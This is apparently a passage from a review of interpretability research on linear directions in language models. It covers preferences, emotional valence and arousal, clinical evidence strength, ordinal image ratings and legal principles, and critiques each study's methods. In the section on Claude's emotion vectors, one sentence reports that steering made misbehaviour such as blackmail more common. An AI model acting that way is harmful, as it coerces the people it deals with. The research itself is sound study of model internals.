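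When Gilg and colleagues applied the first three directions to activations from 20 persona prompts, the second still predicted the personas' utilities almost as well as the first, with a median correlation of 0.55 against 0.58. Topic knowledge could account for part of this, since a persona's preferences also follow topics. The third direction's correlation averaged about 0.50 on personas with positive interests but only 0.16 on those that reverse the model's usual preferences. The researchers conclude that the changes in preference that personas produce involve at least two dimensions. They claim to have found a direction that predicts and steers preferences, but not that it is the only one.

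## Emotional tone and arousal: similar geometry, shifting axes

A preference direction orders tasks roughly from bad to good. Psychologists place emotions on a similar scale called valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. They usually add a second scale, arousal, from calm to excited. "Serene" is pleasant and calm, "ecstatic" is pleasant and excited, and "terrified" is unpleasant and excited. In 1977, Russell and Mehrabian published 300 people's ratings of 151 emotion terms on both scales, and newer lexicons cover tens of thousands of English words. Researchers can therefore find a direction without using these ratings, then use them to check it.

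### 171 emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and Their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for scales for emotional tone and arousal in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Hollowell's reconstruction of their procedure in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), they had 205,200 short stories written about 171 emotions and recorded the model's activations as it read them. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the components that account for half the variance in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text, which left one vector per emotion.

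This procedure uses no ratings of pleasantness or excitement. Yet across the 45 emotions that Russell and Mehrabian also covered, the first principal component of the 171 vectors correlated at 0.81 with human valence ratings, and the second at 0.66 with arousal ratings. Both figures come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Steering with the vectors changed Claude's preferences and made misbehaviour such as blackmail more common.

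Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma-2-27B, a base model from Google, using new stories generated by Claude. At layer 31 of 46, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. With only 45 rated emotions, neither correlation differs significantly from Claude's.

Hollowell also computed a lexical baseline by averaging the fixed embeddings of each story's tokens, with no layers applied. The first component of these averages correlated with valence at 0.48, but the second correlated with arousal at only 0.18. Much of the valence scale can therefore be recovered from word choice, while the arousal scale depends more on what the model computes from the words.

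### Two models read each other's stories

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested whether the result depends on the stories. They used two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote nine stories for every emotion, and each then read both sets. The table gives the correlation between the first component and human valence ratings at selected layers.

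| Layer | Apertus, own stories | Apertus, Gemma's stories | Gemma, Apertus's stories | Gemma, own stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 17 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 23 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 31 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 40 | – | – | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The four peak correlations are similar, at 0.72 to 0.83, but they occur at different depths. In Apertus, the correlation stays near zero for the first half of the model and then rises steeply. In Gemma, it is high by layer 13 and collapses between layers 16 and 17. The depth profile hardly changes with the stories, so it seems to depend mainly on the model.

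Each value comes from a component fitted separately at that layer. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, yet all 142 valence correlations in the paper's full table are positive. The researchers must therefore have dropped the signs or reoriented each component, so the table can't show whether a direction reversed between layers.

### Comparing whole arrangements

To compare layers without relying on any one component, van der Ben and colleagues used centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the 171 emotion vectors from one layer in the rows of a matrix X and those from another layer in Y, and subtract the average row from each. XXᵀ is then a 171-by-171 table of dot products, which records how similar each pair of emotions is, relative to the average. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

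CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the emotions in the same way and close to 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Rotating a layer by Q makes no difference, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 1 even if their valence directions are perpendicular.

In Gemma, every pair of layers had a CKA of at least 0.73, with no abrupt change at layer 17. In Apertus, layers 2–11 were nearly identical to one another, as were layers 22–31. Across the layers in between, CKA fell as low as 0.33 with Apertus's own stories and 0.58 with Gemma's.

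Van der Ben and colleagues infer that Gemma's valence information survives the collapse at layer 17. This may be true, but CKA can't establish it, because the largest differences between items dominate the tables. Suppose that 70% of the variance lies along one direction and 30% along valence. If a later layer keeps the first direction but replaces valence with an unrelated feature of the same size, the CKA is still

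0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.84

The valence directions themselves agreed poorly across layers. For Apertus on its own stories, the cosine between any two layers' directions was at most 0.49 in absolute value. For Gemma on its own stories, even neighbouring layers had cosines only between about −0.55 and 0.55.

These cosines probably overstate how much the directions turn. Each emotion vector comes from only nine stories, and the paper reports no split-half check. Where the first component had no significant correlation with valence, the researchers instead used whichever vector correlated best with the ratings. Unless they restricted this search, it could match any set of ratings, and many of the directions may be mostly noise.

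### When valence is no longer the largest component

If another feature starts to account for more variance than valence does, valence moves from the first component to the second or third, even if the model's representation of it hasn't changed. If two features have similar variance, the components can mix them.

Something like this may explain the late rise in Apertus. With Gemma's stories, the correlation drops from 0.37 at layer 1 to 0.0895 at layer 2, then stays at 0.0894 or 0.0895 through layer 8. This nearly constant value suggests that one very large feature appears at layer 2, dominates the first component and barely changes for several layers. Valence could be present in all of these layers but hidden by that feature.

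Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, found a clear case of this masking in two Qwen2.5 models. At the layers they chose, a single component accounted for more than 99% of the variance in neutral text. They built a valence direction by subtracting the average of four negative emotions from the average of four positive ones, and compared it with a direction fitted to positive and negative tweets. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the cosine between the two directions rose from 0.08 to 0.72 after they removed the dominant component from the emotion vectors. A classifier that predicted the sentiment of tweets from the eight emotion scores was about 88% accurate both before and after the removal, so the sentiment information was present even when the directions appeared unrelated.

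In Hollowell's layer-by-layer results, arousal moves between components. The table compares how well arousal ratings correlate with the second component alone and with the best combination of the second and third.

| Layer of Gemma-2-27B | Second component | Second and third combined |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | −0.41 | 0.71 |
| 31 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The second component's correlation with arousal changes sign between layers 26 and 31, but the two components together predict arousal about equally well at both layers. Some of the combined correlation comes from fitting, but fitting two weights to 45 emotions would produce a correlation of only about 0.2 by chance. The sign depends on how Hollowell oriented the components, so the change doesn't show that the model's own arousal direction reversed.

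The first component can also follow a different scale. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, averaged the activations for about 50 short passages on each of nine emotions and took the first component of the nine averages. In Qwen3-8B, this component was no better than chance at separating positive from negative film reviews halfway through the model, but had an AUC of 0.787 at block 31 of 36. Radwan applied the same method to brain recordings of people watching emotional videos, and joy and fear fell at the same end of the first component, as they would on an arousal scale. That component had an AUC of 0.51 for valence, compared with 0.72 for a direction fitted to valence labels.

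A weak correlation with the first component is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks valence. Fitting a direction to the ratings at layers 17–40 of Gemma-4-E4B and testing it on held-out emotions would show whether the collapse is real.

### Arousal depends on the stories and the list of emotions

The choice of stories barely affected the valence peaks but greatly affected the arousal peaks. With Apertus's stories, the second component's correlation with arousal never exceeded about 0.21 in either model. With Gemma's stories, it peaked at 0.45 in Apertus and 0.43 in Gemma. (The paper's text gives 0.41 for Gemma, but its table has a higher value at another layer.) Both models had higher peaks with Gemma's stories, so the difference can't be due to each model performing best on its own stories.

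Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of emotion, but they didn't analyse the texts. The stories also differ in length, ranging from 65 to 665 words for Apertus and from 81 to 298 for Gemma.

Topics could add noise to both sets. Nine stories can cover at most nine of the 100 topics, so different emotions must have had different topics, and some of the variation among the emotion vectors may come from the topics. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this by using every topic for every emotion. The measure also uses only the second component, so it would miss arousal that had moved to the third, as it did in Hollowell's model.

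The list of emotions matters too. When Hollowell refitted the components on random sets of 27 emotions instead of all 171, the second component's median correlation with arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43. In about two-thirds of the sets, another component tracked arousal better. Hollowell therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though the 0.67 correlation almost exactly matches Claude's. Valence passed the same checks, with correlations of about 0.5 in early layers and 0.74 on average across layers 27–34.

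### Directions fitted to the ratings

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for 27 emotions from labelled texts. At each layer, they used ridge regression to combine the leading components into a valence axis and an arousal axis, fitted to the scores the model gave when asked to rate each emotion word. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best single component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence and 0.54 with arousal, while the fitted axes reached 0.97 and 0.87. Results for two Qwen3 models were similar, at 0.96–0.97 for valence and 0.79–0.81 for arousal.

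Fitting explains part of this improvement, because an unpenalised regression on ten components would correlate at about 0.6 even with random ratings of 27 emotions. In a harder test, Sun and colleagues used the axes to score 44,728 single words and compared the scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They argue that arousal depends on context that single words lack, which fits Hollowell's finding that token embeddings carry little information about arousal.

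Valence was also less sensitive than arousal to the source of the ratings. When Sun and colleagues replaced the model's own ratings with human ones, the old and new valence axes had a cosine above 0.90 at every layer of all three models. For arousal, the lower bound was 0.65.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, used a test that doesn't depend on the order or sign of the components. At each layer, they drew a two-dimensional map of emotions based on how easily a classifier could tell each pair apart, then rotated and rescaled it to best fit human valence and arousal ratings. The fit was better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and at 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B, including Mistral's last 14. Chance would produce about two such layers per model.

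So fitted axes and rotated maps recover the two scales across much of each model's depth, more consistently than single components do. But these tests refit the axis or map at each layer. None of the studies took a valence direction fitted at one layer and applied it unchanged at the others, as Gilg and colleagues did for preference, so whether the axis itself is stable across layers remains untested.

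How the axis is estimated may also explain an apparent difference between model families. Radwan steered sentiment by adding the first component in Llama and Mistral models, but could not do so in Qwen or Gemma models. Sun and colleagues, however, steered both of their Qwen3 models with fitted axes. In Khan and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models, the original valence direction had less effect than the strongest of 50 random directions, but with the dominant component removed it had more effect than all 50. Radwan may therefore have failed to steer the Qwen models because the first component estimates valence poorly in them.

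### Other datasets and prompts

*A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models* (Maheswaran and Desarkar, 2026) tested whether emotion directions transfer across datasets in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It studied six emotion categories, so its results concern separate directions for emotions such as anger and fear, not a graded scale. The study built each direction from pairs of texts, one expressing the target emotion and the other a different one. A direction passed on a new pair if it gave the text expressing the target emotion the higher score.

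Directions built from texts written by a language model were tested on four other collections, including tweets and dialogues. Across 46 comparisons, the transferred directions were never more than 3.5 percentage points less accurate than directions built from the collection itself, and they were often more accurate. Each direction's accuracy was taken at its best layer, and the two layers could differ, so the comparisons show that transfer works somewhere in the model but not that it works at any given layer. The cosines between directions from different datasets were high in middle and late layers. In Gemma's early layers they were low and sometimes negative, and a transferred direction with a negative cosine would tend to rank texts in reverse order.

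Prompts made a larger difference. Maheswaran and Desarkar trained a classifier on the prompt's last token to identify the emotion in a tweet. At Llama's final layer, it was 54% accurate when the prompt was just the tweet and 79% when the prompt also asked for the emotion. With a longer version of that request, accuracy was only 56%. They suggest that a model keeps emotion information in late layers when it needs that information to predict the next word. A direction read from the last token could therefore weaken under a new prompt even if the model still represents the emotion at earlier tokens.

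### Good news and bad news

Using a single valence axis assumes that positive and negative are opposite ends of one feature. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Negative Before Positive* that models process them at different depths. The study used 100 sets of three prompts (good news, bad news and neutral), such as getting into a PhD programme, being rejected from it, and receiving an email about it. Venkatesh copied activations from the good-news or bad-news prompt into a run on the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured the effect with a score that rises when words like "congratulations" become more likely as the next word and falls when words like "sorry" do.

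In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, the effect of good news peaked at 53–66% of the model's depth, and the effect of bad news at 14–27%. If this is right, a direction from negative to positive combines two features that develop separately. Olah's account of features allows a similar split, with separate rays for bigness and smallness. Venkatesh also offers a simpler explanation, that words like "rejected" and "failed" are easy to recognise without much context.

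But the definition of the peak casts doubt on the result for bad news. Venkatesh takes the layer with the maximum change in the score, but bad news should lower the score. If the changes keep their sign, the supposed peak is the layer where copying bad news raised the score most or lowered it least. The paper's heatmaps appear to keep the sign, since brighter cells stand for larger positive effects. The steering results add to the doubt, because adding the bad-news direction from its supposed peak layer had the opposite of the expected effect in the Llama model and little effect in the Qwen models. Recomputing the peaks from the largest drop in the score would show whether the effect of bad news really peaks at an earlier layer.

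## Graded judgements: clinical evidence, image ratings and legal principles

Rating how pleasant an emotion is takes little more than knowing the word, but grading the evidence for a medical treatment takes some knowledge of the research. A direction for evidence strength could show which of a model's medical statements rest on weak evidence. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such a direction in 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Six were adapted to medicine and four were trained for reasoning.

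### A four-level scale of evidence

The study has 20,611 graded claims, such as "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy", on four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. A linear classifier used the activation of a claim's last token to estimate the probability of each level. With the levels numbered from 1 to 4, the claim's score is

s = 1·p₁ + 2·p₂ + 3·p₃ + 4·p₄

This orders the claims in much the same way as a projection onto one direction, though it isn't strictly such a projection because the four probabilities come from four sets of weights.

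The classifiers recovered some of the order in every model. The AUC for separating each level from the other three, averaged over the levels, had a median of 0.718 across models, compared with 0.448 for shuffled labels. The median Spearman correlation between score and grade was 0.372. Both figures come from 3,093 claims not used for training or for choosing the layer.

Performance rose over roughly the first third of the layers and then stayed flat, though each layer had its own newly fitted classifier. The models also agreed to some degree. Their scores had a significant positive correlation in all 231 pairs of models, with a median of 0.393.

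For 19 of the 22 models, the classifiers were no more accurate than answering "low" every time, which would be right for 48.5% of the test claims. The classifiers put a median of 47.0% of claims on the right level, which Tayebi Arasteh compares with 25% for random guessing.

### What the grades measure

Most of the labels come from automated ratings rather than expert judgement. Trialstreamer, a database that processes reports of clinical trials automatically, supplied 19,870 of the claims, or 96%. It estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. The study ranked the claims by that estimate and labelled the top quarter moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. Each of these labels therefore measures how a program rated one trial relative to others. If the program relies on the wording of the report, a claim's wording may predict its label without any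 judgement of the evidence.

The high level contains no Trialstreamer claims. Of its 513 claims, 395 come from a list of medical reversals, which are established practices that later trials overturned. Tayebi Arasteh graded these claims high because the practices once seemed well supported, and describes each text as stating the old belief. But the one example printed in full reports the trial that overturned the practice, and ends by calling the result a reversal. The reversal texts also have a median length of 130 words, compared with 22 for Trialstreamer claims, so a classifier can probably recognise them easily.

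This could raise the average AUC considerably. If the AUC for the high level were close to 1, the other three levels would average only about 0.62. When the study tested classifiers within a single source, the median AUC was 0.599.

### Words alone do better

As a lexical baseline, Tayebi Arasteh trained a classifier on the words and short strings of characters in each claim, giving more weight to rare ones. Its AUC was 0.789, higher than the best result from any model's activations (0.757).

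Combining the activations with the word classifier's score gave an average AUC 0.056 below that of the words alone, and no model's activations improved on the words. The combined classifier could have matched the words by ignoring the activations, so its lower score suggests that it overfitted the thousands of additional coordinates. The activations may still contain information that the words don't.

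A more informative test statistically removes the word classifier's score and measures how well the activations still predict the grade. The remaining correlation was 0.114. The study reports that it was significant in none of the 22 models, which is puzzling because, with 3,093 claims, a correlation of 0.114 is about six standard errors from zero. The activations may carry a little information beyond the words, but apparently not much. They contain more than the simplest surface cues, since they outperform a classifier based on length, hedging and word frequency by 0.113.

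A matched-text test compares activation-based and word-based scores on pairs of claims with different grades. It sorts the pairs by how similar their wording is and counts how often each score ranks the better-supported claim higher. When two claims use almost the same words, a word-based score performs at about chance, so any advantage for the activation-based score would have to come from something other than wording.

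The activations had no such advantage. They were less accurate than the words at ordering pairs, by 8.4 percentage points in the least similar third, 8.9 in the middle third and 8.4 in the most similar third. However, the planned group of near-duplicates was empty, because the collection has almost no near-identical claims with different grades. Randomly paired claims usually concern different trials, so even the pairs in the most similar third may share few words. A decisive test would need claims written specially in matched pairs.

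### How models can agree without sharing a concept

If two models' scores had nothing in common except the true grade, and each correlated at 0.372 with it, they would correlate with each other at about 0.372², or 0.14. The observed median correlation of 0.393 is much higher, so the models must share something besides the grade, including some of their mistakes.

Vocabulary could explain this agreement. Suppose, for example, that "double-blind" is more common in claims with good grades and "pilot" in claims with poor ones. All 22 models receive the same words, and their activations retain much of that information. All 22 classifiers also learn from the same labelled claims, so each learns to raise the score for "double-blind" and lower it for "pilot". They will then agree on new claims that contain these words, even when the grade doesn't fit the pattern.

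If two scores each correlate at r with a shared cue and are otherwise unrelated, their correlation with each other is r². If both models' scores correlated at 0.63 with the same mixture of word cues, that would be enough to produce the observed correlation of 0.393. Removing the word classifier's score from both models' scores before comparing them would show how much agreement is left.

### New topics and new grading systems

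A general feature for evidence strength should also work on unfamiliar topics. When Tayebi Arasteh trained the classifiers on some clinical topics and tested them on others, the median AUC fell from 0.718 to 0.580. AUCs for individual topics ranged from 0.387 for excessive alcohol use to 1.000 for cardiovascular disease. The high values came from topics where recognising the source of a claim was enough to recover its grade.

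Classifiers did not transfer between grading systems. Besides Trialstreamer, the study used recommendations from two American expert panels, the US Preventive Services Task Force and the Community Preventive Services Task Force. Classifiers trained on two of the three systems and tested on the third had a median AUC of 0.520, no better than the 0.531 for shuffled labels.

The labels may cause part of this failure. A strong recommendation against a community programme counts as high-grade evidence, while a recommendation against a preventive service counts as very low. A probe that followed evidence strength perfectly would therefore be marked wrong on one of the two. Only two community findings are recommendations against a programme, but 19 of the 122 preventive-service claims are recommendations against a service. The amount of training data also varies greatly, since only 346 claims remain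 when Trialstreamer is left out and the other two systems are used. The test therefore can't rule out a feature for evidence strength, but it gives no sign that the classifiers found one.

Tayebi Arasteh also argues that evidence grade is distinct from truth because the two directions are perpendicular. This is weak support, since unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. On the data built to separate grade from truth, the classifiers distinguished high from low grades with an AUC of 0.999. However, the high-grade and low-grade claims in that data came mostly from different sources, so the "grade" direction probably reflected the source.

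### Larger models, weaker probes

Grades were somewhat harder to recover from larger models. Among the six Qwen3 models, the AUC fell from 0.757 at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.704 at 14 billion, then rose to 0.725 at 32 billion. The reasoning models had the lowest average AUC, 0.022 below the others. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface word patterns, which a linear classifier can read directly.

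The classifier may be responsible instead. Activations in the smallest Qwen3 model have 1,024 numbers, while those in the two largest have 5,120. With the same training claims and the same penalty, a classifier with five times as many weights can overfit more. This doesn't explain every result, since Llama-3.3-70B has even wider activations and an AUC of 0.727. Tuning the penalty separately for each model would help show whether the classifier is responsible.

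A graded judgement can also become easier to decode as models grow. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict the difficulty of competition maths problems, estimated from people's performance. The best Spearman correlation was 0.88, and larger models generally gave higher correlations. For simpler maths problems, with difficulty estimated from language models' performance, the best correlation was only 0.58, and correlations rose little with model size. The two sets of problems differ in other ways, but Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that labels based on models' performance are noisier. Automated labels may weaken the results for clinical evidence in the same way.

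### What models answer when asked

The models could not state the evidence grades accurately. When Tayebi Arasteh asked them to choose one of the four levels, a median of 22.2% of their answers were right without examples and 21.8% with two examples per level, compared with 25% for random guessing. The stated grades had almost no correlation with the true ones (−0.034 without examples and 0.075 with them), while the classifiers' scores had a median correlation of 0.342 in this comparison. The results without examples exclude six models that answered in the wrong format or gave nearly every claim the same grade.

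Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain information about evidence strength that their answers don't express. The correlations do show a gap between what a classifier can recover and what the models' answers convey. But the accuracy gap of 25 to 27 percentage points is partly due to the classifiers having more information. They learned how common each level was from thousands of labels, while the models were given at most eight examples, spread equally over the levels. The models also weren't given the information that "moderate" was the highest grade a Trialstreamer claim could receive.

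A classifier that uses only the words also beats the stated grades, so the gap isn't evidence that the models represent how strong the research is. Adding the grade direction to the activations of six models gave no such evidence either, since it changed their stated certainty no more than adding a random direction did.

### Rating images with and without a scale

Models that accept images show a similar gap. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, tested four of them on eight age groups, five grades of an eye disease called diabetic retinopathy, five decades of photographs and five levels of aesthetic quality. They fitted linear probes to activations from three sites:

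- the average over the image's tokens, with a neutral prompt asking for a caption
- the last token before the answer, with the same neutral prompt
- the last token before the answer, with a designed prompt that describes the scale and asks for a rating

They report these correlations for three of the models. The table gives the Spearman correlations for Gemma-4, each from the best layer.

| Scale | Image tokens, neutral | Last token, neutral | Last token, designed |
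|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| Retinopathy | 0.362 | 0.255 | 0.757 |
| Decade | 0.430 | 0.551 | 0.773 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.794 | 0.838 | 0.919 |

Age and aesthetic quality are easy to read from the last token even when the prompt asks only for a caption. The other two scales depend heavily on the prompt. Across the three models, replacing the designed prompt with the neutral one lowered the correlation from 0.756–0.758 to 0.255–0.365 for retinopathy, and from 0.773–0.843 to 0.551–0.586 for decades. The neutral prompt leaves out the description of the scale, the role given to the model, and the instruction to choose a broad category before a specific level.

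The retinopathy result is weak evidence that the probes captured the order of the disease grades. About 73% of the images show no disease, and these ties limit the Spearman correlation to at most 0.774. A probe that perfectly separated healthy eyes from diseased ones, but ordered the four disease grades at random, would score 0.755. The reported 0.756–0.758 is almost the same, so the probes may have detected only whether disease was present.

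The correlation for retinopathy is also about 0.75 by layer 2 in all three models and hardly changes afterwards. Two layers are unlikely to be enough to detect the disease so reliably, so it is worth checking whether the inputs for healthy and diseased eyes differ in some other way. Li and colleagues also used test data to select the probes for every scale except decades, which inflates those correlations somewhat.

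Decades give a cleaner comparison because each has the same number of photographs. With the designed prompt, the correlation in Qwen3-VL rises from 0.39 at layer 4 to 0.84 at layer 28, which is consistent with the information building up gradually across layers.

### Does the prompt reveal the order or create it?

Every image comes with the same designed prompt, so the information that one photograph is older than another has to come from the image. But the prompt can affect whether the model carries that information to the last token, and whether the information lies along a line there.

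Image encoders, which turn pictures into vectors, can order images without any prompt. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, fitted a linear direction for each scale in seven encoders. For age, on the same face collection that Li and colleagues used, the average Spearman correlation was 0.861 and the best was 0.928. For decade, on the same photograph collection, the average was 0.680 and the best was 0.820. Before training, the same encoders averaged 0.266 for age and 0.324 for decade. These encoders aren't the ones inside the four multimodal models, but the results show that much of the order can exist before a model processes a question.

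So for age and decades, the prompt probably helps the model extract ordinal information that is already in the image. The low correlations at the image tokens don't contradict this, because averaging over all the tokens can hide a detail that occupies only a small part of a photograph. There is no comparable evidence for retinopathy, because Sonthalia and colleagues didn't test it.

A separate transfer test is needed to tell whether the order lies along the same direction under different prompts. Li and colleagues trained readouts on activations from six layers under the designed prompt and used them to adjust the probability of each digit the model could answer with. They then applied the same readouts without refitting under a bare question, which asks for a rating but gives no background. The table shows how often each model chose the right decade. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

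| Model | Bare question, no readouts (%) | Bare question, readouts (%) | Designed prompt, readouts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 27.8 | 51.3 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 32.8 | 42.2 | 75.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 24.5 | 39.2 | 73.3 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 21.6 | 36.8 | 72.3 |

The readouts helped in every model, so part of what they learned applies under both prompts. However, they worked much better with the prompt they were trained on. If the new prompt shifts all the scores, accuracy may understate how much of the order is preserved.

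Directions for images also transfer only partly between datasets. When Sonthalia and colleagues applied an age direction from one collection of faces to another, the correlation was 0.68 one way and 0.55 the other, compared with 0.81 and 0.91 for directions fitted to the collection itself. The two directions had a cosine of 0.36. They still transferred better than the clinical classifiers did, and the age labels at least measure the same thing in both collections. But a direction for aesthetic quality had a correlation of 0.45 with the ratings in a second collection of photographs, and 0.49 with the number of people in one set of crowd pictures. The correlation on a new dataset therefore needs to be compared with correlations on unrelated scales.

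### How much of the gap comes from the prompt

A better prompt can remove most of the gap between encoded and stated ratings on one scale and hardly any on another. With the bare question, Gemma-4 gave the right retinopathy grade for 13.7% of images. With the designed prompt it got 82.8% right without any readouts, compared with 73% for always answering "no disease". On the decade scale, the designed prompt raised its accuracy only from 24.5% to 29.2%, although a linear probe reached 70.1%. The clinical study used only two ways of asking, so a fuller description of its scale might have produced better answers.

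Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the last step of the computation, in which a matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible token. About 1% of the squared length of the probe's direction lies in the space spanned by the digit tokens. Five to eight digits span very few of the thousands of dimensions, so a random direction would have only 0.1–0.3% of its squared length there. The low figure is therefore weak evidence of a bottleneck.

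*CueClash* (2026) reports a related gap in two vision-language models, where a linear probe recovered far more information about depth in pictures than the models showed in the depth maps they drew.

### Legal principles before and after instruction tuning

Landmark US Supreme Court cases provide a small test of how further training affects graded judgements. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 49 cases from 0 to 1 on how much each of five principles drove the majority opinion. The principles were free expression, equal protection, due process, federalism, and privacy or liberty. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models then received the facts of each case, the legal question and a note listing the principles. Ridge regression predicted the five scores from each model's activation at the prompt's last token.

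The experiment included a shuffled-label control because there were far fewer cases than coordinates. All the instruction-tuned models except Qwen2.5-32B, whose results looked like noise, beat the control more than 99% of the time. None of the base models beat it consistently. The difference between base and instruction-tuned versions was largest in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-27B.

Models may acquire these legal concepts during instruction tuning, or, as with the preference probes, the tuning may only teach them to gather the information at the last token, where the probe reads it. The neutral and designed prompts for images produced a similar difference within a single model. Reading the activations at several positions in the base models would help distinguish a missing concept from one stored elsewhere. With only 49 cases, the test could also miss a weak signal.

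The shuffles rule out overfitting as an explanation for the positive results, but not topic recognition. A case about a newspaper or a protest probably involves free expression, so a probe could predict high and low scores without representing degrees of influence. The attention heads most associated with the principles attended mainly to words outside a short list of legal keywords such as "speech" and "press", but many other words can also identify a speech case. A lexical baseline on the case facts would be a better check.

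Steering in Gemma-2-27B gave mixed results. Adding a principle's direction made the principle appear in 11 of 25 opinions that had not mentioned it, but lowered its rank in four. Subtracting the direction removed the principle from five opinions and made it more prominent in seven. If the direction controlled how much weight the model gave the principle, subtracting it should have made the principle less prominent.
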